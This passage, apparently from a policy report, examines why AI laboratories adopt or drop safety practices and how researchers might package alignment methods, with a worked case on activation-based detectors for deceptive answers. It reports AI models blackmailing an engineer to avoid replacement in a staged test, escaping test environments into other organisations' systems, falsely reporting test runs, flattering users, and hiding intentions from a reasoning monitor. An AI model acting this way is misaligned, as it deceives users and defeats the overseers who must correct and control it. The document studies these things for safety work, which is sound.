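2. The model writes several answers to each new prompt, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give scores that predict these rankings. If it gives one answer a 2 and another a 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 1)), or about 73%.
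3. The language model writes many more answers and learns to produce ones that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from its earlier behaviour, because it might otherwise find odd text that earns high scores but that people would dislike.

OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, published in early 2022, showed why a company would want to train its models with human feedback. A model trained only on internet text continues whatever it is given, so GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same kind. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The feedback training for the largest version used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

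OpenAI made the new models the default for its business customers that January. It used a similar method for ChatGPT, which by one widely quoted estimate reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022.

Rivals then had strong reasons to follow. Customers could tell the difference within one conversation, and a laboratory that did the training benefited whatever others did. This matches the fourth row of the two-firm example, where a lone adopter wins sales from its rival. OpenAI had also published its method. Anthropic soon reduced the need for human labour by having an AI model supply many of the ratings, using a written list of principles. All major laboratories now train their chat models on human or AI preferences in some form.

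Commercial success also shaped human-feedback training, which rewards answers that people like, including flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become far too agreeable. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some safety researchers also argue that human feedback sped up the AI race by turning language models into products people would pay for. The spread of human-feedback training is therefore good evidence that laboratories adopt alignment methods that improve their products, but weak evidence that they will adopt methods that don't.

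### Filters, system cards and capability tests

Misuse classifiers spread at first for a similar reason. They make a model easier to sell, because a shop doesn't want the chatbot on its website to produce hate speech. OpenAI released a free moderation tool for its customers in August 2022, and Meta published a classifier called Llama Guard in December 2023.

Classifiers against chemical and biological weapons do much less for ordinary customers, and promises seem to have mattered in their adoption. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections for any model that might help people make such weapons. When Anthropic couldn't rule this out for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned them on, including its new classifiers. OpenAI took a similar step under its own policy two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent. Both laboratories accepted extra cost and some wrong refusals because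 of rules they had written for themselves.

Both companies also offer rewards for finding weaknesses in these defences. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one against GPT-5.5, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

System cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, are common too, but companies choose what to put in them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks they had promised to cover.

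A company can also publish a card late or not at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, although it had promised to share test results. xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 that November.

Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for making weapons, mainly protect the public. They still spread among the leading American laboratories, perhaps because a laboratory can run many of them automatically and the results don't oblige it to do anything. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a failed test to a release decision, so by the measure used for security protocols, xAI has adopted the tests without enforcing them.

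Adoption has been weaker for more demanding tests. In a human uplift trial, researchers test whether people with access to an AI model do better at a dangerous task than a control group without it. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and none of the nine companies in the Index reported one for the flagship model under review. A company can therefore drop a test from one release to the next without announcing it.

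### Watermarks on pictures and on text

Laboratories have a fairly good record of watermarking images, although watermarking is often given as an example of a technique they failed to adopt. Wang and colleagues studied 16 companies, eight of which made models that produce pictures, video or sound. Those eight met an average of 84% of the criteria for marking such content. The average for all 16 was higher, at 92%, but only because companies that made no such models got credit automatically. In a statement published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, Amazon said that it builds invisible, tamper-resistant watermarks into the output of its Nova image and video models.

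An invisible mark does not make a picture less useful to most customers. Companies could also share the work through an industry group that sets a common format for recording where a picture came from. Six of the eight companies sat on its steering committee.

Text is different, because many users don't want others to know that a machine wrote it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark and had debated for about two years whether to release it. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to wait. OpenAI also worried that the mark would be easy to remove, for instance by translating the text, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Google nevertheless began to watermark text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024,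 so competition did not rule the technique out.

### Outside testing and alignment audits

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small non-profit, now called METR, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. METR also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Three years later, outside testing was normal among the industry's top companies but not among the rest. The Future of Life Institute found evidence of outside testing for the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found none for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and the Chinese company Z.ai said it had commissioned no such testing.

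Laboratories still control much of the testing process. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave testers at most two to three weeks of continuous access. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish anything about the period before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system card. Testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff had been using it widely, which is too late to catch a model before it causes harm inside the company. Meta's testers finished before its staff began using the model widely.

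Independent review, in which outside experts check whether a laboratory ran its own tests properly and drew the right conclusions, has spread even less. The Index found no mention of it at any of the nine companies. Cost is probably not the only obstacle, since a reviewer could contradict the company just before a launch.

Published alignment audits are newer. In May 2025, Anthropic released a long assessment of Claude Opus 4's behaviour. In one staged scenario, the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it, and news outlets around the world reported the result. A laboratory that searches thoroughly for such behaviour and reports it may look worse than one that never checks.

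Even so, others followed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer and published the results. By 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had examined models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the UK's AI Security Institute had examined Claude. Audits also give a laboratory's engineers scores to improve. Rinehart warns, however, that the gains of 2025 may not continue as models become much more capable.

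### Scoring the promises

Companies made two early sets of promises to governments. In 2023, 15 companies agreed to commitments drawn up with the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

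Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published about itself, and agreed on 76% of the answers before discussing the rest. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

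A company may score low because it hasn't disclosed what it does, sometimes for good reasons, such as not wanting to describe its defences to thieves. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already closer to meeting the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor what companies did, so nobody can compare their behaviour before and after they signed.

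The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework. Very few had done so before the summit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks that September and 13 more that had promised to publish one by February 2025. Stelling and colleagues later found 12 companies with frameworks, while six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published one.

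Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was only 34%. These standards are harsh for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where banks already use methods such as internal audits and board committees.

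The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company that broke detailed promises would still score well, and a short document would score badly even if the company had strong private safeguards. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The Future of Life Institute's Index covers practice as well as promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators and answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

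| Company | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

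The Index isn't neutral. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and whether it answered the institute's survey. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and the other two studies also put OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top. The three studies differ much more on how good the leaders are than on which companies lead. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate evidence of a step in the right direction, while the others assessed whether the steps would be enough.

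### When a rival moves

A safety framework matters most when following it would cost a company customers. Several companies have now written their rivals' behaviour into their frameworks.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world anyway and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

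This reasoning has some merit, because if anyone can get dangerous instructions from one chatbot, a strict filter on another mostly sends people to the first. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that stops 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the rival. A third laboratory that compares itself with these two could then lower its safeguards too, and no company would have broken a promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised this feature in all the leading frameworks, and the institute concluded that it encourages a collective race to the bottom.

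Google DeepMind's framework also changed in 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the new version lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The new version replaced a specific warning sign, AI that doubles the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, with a vaguer one about "substantially accelerating" progress.

xAI's draft of February 2025 had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released that July, went past the draft's threshold for hacking. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the changes at the two companies, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether they had learned something or simply wanted more room.

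Anthropic's change was the most striking, because its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 had been the template for the others. The policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, whatever anyone else did. By May 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Version 3, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

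Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research on the most capable models. It had hoped that its policy would lead to rules for everyone, but this had mostly not happened. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports, some with outside review. Supporters of this flexibility also argue that rigid rules can distort judgement, because a company that must stop when a test shows danger has a reason to doubt the test.

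One of the Index's reviewers replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That seems a fair description of the effect on trust. A promise to pause alone was meant to hold even if rivals didn't pause, and a company that drops it because they haven't makes every similar promise harder to believe. But Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would have achieved little, and the models of AI races give different estimates of how far rivals would slow down in response. Stelling and colleagues note that, unlike the two companies whose changes they tracked, Anthropic published its reasons, so others could at least argue with them.

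Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. In the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each said they would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries all stopped together under terms everyone could verify. The two-firm example predicts this pattern for a costly safeguard.

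### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the Accord asks for:

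- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including whether they break into computer systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The part about break-ins followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures.

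A competitor, not the government, seems to have started the process. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea and sent round a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but didn't sign. The text had no penalties or deadlines.

According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the six companies agreed in December to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their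 work.

Some of the accord changes little, because the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The outside auditor and the board committee are more significant, because most companies' frameworks described little independent oversight of safety decisions. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI was the only one of the six signatories to describe a proper board committee for AI risk, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audits.

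The Accord's weakness is that it doesn't define a good result. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can then confirm that a company met its own standard, even if that standard is low. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and auditors can start from at least one existing standard, which the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies. But none of the reported commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so outsiders may have the same difficulty that Wang and colleagues had with the promises of 2023.

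### What the law now requires

The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Some practices that companies began voluntarily have become law elsewhere, so following them there no longer counts as voluntary adoption.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A $1 million penalty would be 0.1% of the $1 billion that the laboratory in the earlier example spends on computing each year. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since they are less likely to violate a framework that promises less.

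When a large developer releases a new frontier model, California requires it to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The state does not require outside testing, so a developer could presumably report that no outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act has a similar provision.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, imposing duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, but the duties apply even to companies that don't sign. Those that sign must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators enough time, information and access, including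 to versions of the model with few safeguards.

Illinois has the most detailed rules on auditors. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the state's SB 315, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These terms address some of the problems the Accord leaves open, though the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

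These laws mostly require companies to write down a plan, follow it and disclose parts of it. None requires a laboratory to train on human feedback or use a particular classifier. The laws may already have had some effect, since the Index found that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But at around that time, four of the five were weakening their pledges to pause, the firmest commitment in their frameworks.

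Governments can also use powers unrelated to safety frameworks. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under export-control rules, citing national security.

### Pressure from staff and leaders

Employees have some power over laboratories because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. Their clearest successes concern the right to speak. In May 2024, reports emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or else lose their shares. After an outcry inside and outside the company, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements. Anthropic later promised in its safety policy not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and both companies have since published whistleblower policies.

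Seven of the nine companies in the Index have not published a whistleblowing policy, though Google DeepMind and Meta have shared some details of theirs. Even a good policy may not protect whistleblowers. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

Staff have had less lasting influence on what companies build. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also loosened their limits on military work between 2024 and 2026.

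OpenAI's staff could not secure resources that the company had publicly promised them. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on aligning much more capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, partly over concerns about safety. Leaving OpenAI may therefore have influenced the industry more than arguing within it did, but it also created another competitor in AI development.

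Employees do not always press for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal power to put its mission before the company's commercial interests, but the company's value depended on its staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

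Leaders can keep a promise if they are willing to lose business over it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models because it would not allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Anthropic kept its promise, but the promise covered less than some people may have assumed. When asked about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use hadn't crossed the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision.

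At most laboratories, safety staff can advise but not decide. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the Index's reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release that executives wanted.

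## How to package an alignment method so that laboratories use it

A safety team that can only advise needs other people's agreement to get a method into a product. The method's designers can make it easier for those people to agree. The security rollouts show some ways to do this, but not all of them apply to AI laboratories.

### Which security lessons carry over

Of the lessons from security protocols, those about network effects apply least well to alignment methods. A laboratory can use many of these methods alone, so there is usually no adoption threshold, and persuading a third of the laboratories would not make the rest follow. There are so few laboratories that it makes more sense to ask what each one needs.

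Laboratories copy each other, as they did with human-feedback training, but they can only copy what they can see. Anyone can look up a domain's DMARC record, but outsiders can't check whether a laboratory runs a particular detector, how often it raises an alarm, or what staff do about it. Because of this secrecy, laboratories feel less pressure to keep up with rivals, and outside researchers have to design for systems they have never seen.

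Laboratories also face less outside pressure than websites did. Chrome could warn people about HTTP pages because it stood between them and the website, whereas people reach ChatGPT or Claude mostly through the company's own site, app or API. Without that pressure, a laboratory has less reason to act, because it would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Alignment methods also need more upkeep than security protocols. A certificate works on any web server, but a detector trained on one model's internal activations generally has to be retrained for the next model, so the laboratory must decide at every release whether to retrain it.

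The lessons about cost, defaults and benefit to a lone adopter apply much better to laboratories, because none of them depends on how many others adopt. Defaults may work even better for laboratories than for security protocols, because a laboratory that serves its own models doesn't have to work around old firewalls or origin servers.

### Six design rules

Each rule in the table relies on a mechanism that mattered in at least one security rollout.

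| Rule | How it should help | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a cost sheet measured at production scale | Staff can see whether the method fits a limited safety budget | Google measured the slowdown from post-quantum encryption before making it a default |
| Ship working code for common training and serving systems | It saves scarce engineering time | Certbot let students set up HTTPS when many could not do it by hand |
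| Make the method useful to one laboratory alone | Nobody has to wait for a rival | SSH protected an organisation as soon as its administrator installed it |
| Add a benefit to the product | Customers' gains offset the alignment tax | SSH displayed remote programs automatically |
| Let the laboratory switch it on by stages | An early mistake affects few customers | Chrome labelled password pages first |
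| Find an owner inside the firm | Somebody argues for the method and maintains it | Brian Acton backed encryption at WhatsApp |

### A worked case: detecting deceptive answers

Suppose a university team invents a detector that reads a model's activations (its internal numbers) and flags answers that seem to contradict what the model represents internally as true. In the team's paper, the detector works well on a small open model.

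This detector is hypothetical, but Google has put a similar one into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that read activations to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed detectors that now run in public versions of Gemini.

The university team has a harder labelling problem. Security experts can read a request and judge whether it is an attack, but labelling an answer as deceptive requires knowing what the model took to be true. The easy way to get examples is to tell a model to lie, but a model that deceives unprompted may look quite different internally.

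A detector should be tested on text as long as it will encounter in use. Google's main difficulty was long prompts. A simple detector that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, some about a million tokens long. Averaging dilutes the signal because most tokens score low. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token answer are deceptive and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01.

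The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks. Using only the highest-scoring tokens causes false alarms, because a long text offers more chances for a stray high score. One version that did this flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but the training cost 22 times as much.

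A coding agent can easily produce a transcript hundreds of pages long, so the university team should test its method on transcripts of that length before it approaches a laboratory.

Published measurements cover some of the overhead a laboratory would want to know about. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports delay, *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports memory, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports training time.

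| Cost | Measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from copying the activations | None detectable for one request, 0.067% for eight at once | *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* |
| Peak memory | 6.5–7.0 GB with a built-in detector, 8.0–22.8 GB with a separate guard model | *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* |
| Training | Up to two hours on one chip, once the activations are stored | *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* |
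| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% for the selected detector | Kramár and colleagues |
| People's time to review alarms | Not measured | |

The first two rows come from open models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the delay figure excludes the time the detector takes to run. A laboratory would want the same measurements on a model and workload like its own.

The cost of reviewing alarms, which is missing from the table, could easily be the largest. Suppose a laboratory's models give 10 million answers a day, one in 10,000 is deceptive, and the detector catches 80% of the deceptive ones. It then raises 800 correct alarms a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it also raises about 70,000 wrong ones, so only about 1% of alarms are correct. If one person can review 200 alarms a day, the laboratory needs about 354 reviewers.

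If a larger model first checks each alarm, dismissing 98% of the wrong ones and keeping 90% of the correct ones, about 2,120 alarms remain. A third of these are correct, and 11 reviewers can handle them all. The larger model has to read only 0.7% of answers.

Google tested a similar arrangement, in which the detector decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that this combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap for many of the combinations they compared. When they set the thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. An academic paper that weights both errors equally is likely to recommend thresholds that product teams would reject.

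**Code.** The team can't see a laboratory's private systems, but it can minimize the code that has to work with them. The core could be a function that takes an array of activations and returns a score. It could be written in PyTorch, the most common toolkit for training models, and come with a working example for an open serving program such as vLLM. The team should also release the training code, since the laboratory will have to retrain the detector for each new model.

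Licensing also affects adoption. Thaler and Aboba describe WAP, an early system for bringing the web to mobile phones. Two patents required royalties, and taking part in maintaining the standard cost $27,000. Rivals were easier to deploy, and WAP failed. A university that patents its detector and negotiates a license with each laboratory separately could delay adoption by a year.

The detector already works for a single laboratory, but most of its benefit may go to the public. The team can give laboratories more reason to adopt it by starting with a kind of deception that annoys paying customers. A coding agent that falsely reports running tests wastes its user's time, and a laboratory that reduced such reports could advertise the improvement. Thaler and Aboba likewise suggest narrowing a protocol's purpose to the area where it can succeed most easily.

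The drawback is that the laboratory may tune the detector to catch false reports about tests and lose interest in rarer, more dangerous deception. The team could provide a separate score for each, so that neglect of either is visible. It should also warn laboratories not to reward models for passing the detector. OpenAI found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions, and training against a detector of activations could have the same result.

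**Switching it on.** A cautious rollout could go like this:

1. Run the detector on stored transcripts from pre-release tests.
2. Run it on 1% of live traffic and record the scores without acting on them.
3. Send alarms to the larger model and then to reviewers.
4. Extend it to all traffic by default, and require the people who approve a release to consider the rate of confirmed deception.

The second stage matters because a threshold from a paper may not hold on a laboratory's own traffic. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on one set of test cases. For another set, the method returned no threshold because it had only 23 harmless examples. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, 23 examples would produce no false alarms about 9% of the time (0.9²³), which is too often to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.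 By the same reasoning, to be 95% confident of a rate below one in 1,000, a laboratory needs about 3,000 independent harmless examples, even if none of them sets off the detector.

A laboratory could also stay at the second stage indefinitely, as most domain owners did with a DMARC policy of "none". Stalling would be harder if the laboratory agreed beforehand on a date for the next step and a false-alarm rate at which it would go ahead.

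The method needs an owner who will retrain the detector, answer complaints and defend its small share of the computing budget when a launch is late. The best owner is probably an engineer on the team that serves the model, since that team can switch the detector off. Kramár and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, so Google's detectors had insiders from the start. Redwood Research thinks it reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies who implement techniques that need few resources will be an important source of risk reduction. Its post also reports that company staff often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things. The university team could lend a student to the laboratory for a summer to find out early whether its idea is practical.

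### Inspect, Petri and PropensityBench

Several real packages have followed some of these rules, and so far the ones with the best-documented users are tools for testing models.

In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models. It handles work that every testing team would otherwise repeat, such as recording results and giving a model a sealed-off computer to use. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. By June 2026, over 240 people had contributed code to Inspect. METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-4, had built its own testing platform on it, and other governments had adopted it.

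*Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect. Apollo expected to spend weeks moving its tests across, and worried about losing control over the design and waiting longer for new features. It tried Inspect for three months. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours, and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that Apollo would have needed months to build itself. The quality of support seems to have mattered about as much as the code, which is a problem for academics who publish their software and move on to the next paper.

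Another reason for Apollo was that converting its tests into its partners' formats had been painful, and it hoped everyone would settle on Inspect. A shared testing tool becomes more useful as more people write tests for it, which makes it an exception to the rule that network effects matter little for AI laboratories.

Apollo and METR test other companies' models, so their choices are weaker evidence about what a frontier laboratory would adopt. Anthropic, which is a frontier laboratory, released the automated auditor Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

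Petri's origin was also a problem. In the first published comparison, Anthropic found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly better than GPT-5's. The result may well have been right, but a rival would have had little reason to trust it. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri in May 2026 to a non-profit that specialises in evaluation. Anthropic said the move would help people across the industry see the results as neutral. The founders of Let's Encrypt chose a non-profit for similar reasons. It is too early to tell whether the transfer will lead rival laboratories to use Petri, and Anthropic's announcement names none as users.

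The clearest case of a frontier laboratory adopting an outside package is Meta's use of PropensityBench, which tests how models behave under simulated pressure. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), researchers led by the university developed PropensityBench, and Meta used it on its Muse Spark model before release.

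All three packages are easy to adopt because they run separately from the product. They add no delay for customers, block no requests, and leave the laboratory free to ignore the results. A laboratory would have to accept much more to run a detector on live traffic, so Inspect's success doesn't show that laboratories would adopt one as readily.

### Sharing between rivals

Some useful material, such as a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, is too dangerous to publish. Laboratories can exchange it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*).

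A year or so later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data on dangerous questions about biology and hacking. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies that are not members. It gives no figures for how much members shared or how often they changed a model as a result, so outsiders cannot check whether the exchange improved safety.

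Members seem most eager to share information when doing so protects them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy a model by training on its answers. All three lose money to such copying, so they all gain from the exchange. They may also gain from sharing jailbreaks, since a prompt that works on one model often works on others, and a laboratory that hears of it early can fix its own model before attackers try it there.

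### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who work together on safety also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Courts would probably judge joint testing in the second way. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could see it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

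Existing law gives joint research some protection in antitrust cases. A company that loses such a case normally pays three times the damage it caused, but under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies in a qualifying joint venture can limit this to the actual damage. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect laboratories that agreed to a pause. Under a 2015 law, sharing information about cyber threats is exempt from antitrust rules, and Felstead thinks some exchanges between laboratories might already fall under it.

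Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter companies even from lawful cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US antitrust law, had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. By February 2026 they were asking for public comment on whether to issue new ones.

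In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one.

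AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that the leaders wanted to protect their position. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown would also spare the leaders from competition. But the debate over an exemption can make antitrust law seem stricter than it is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that laboratories already have several ways to work together on safety.

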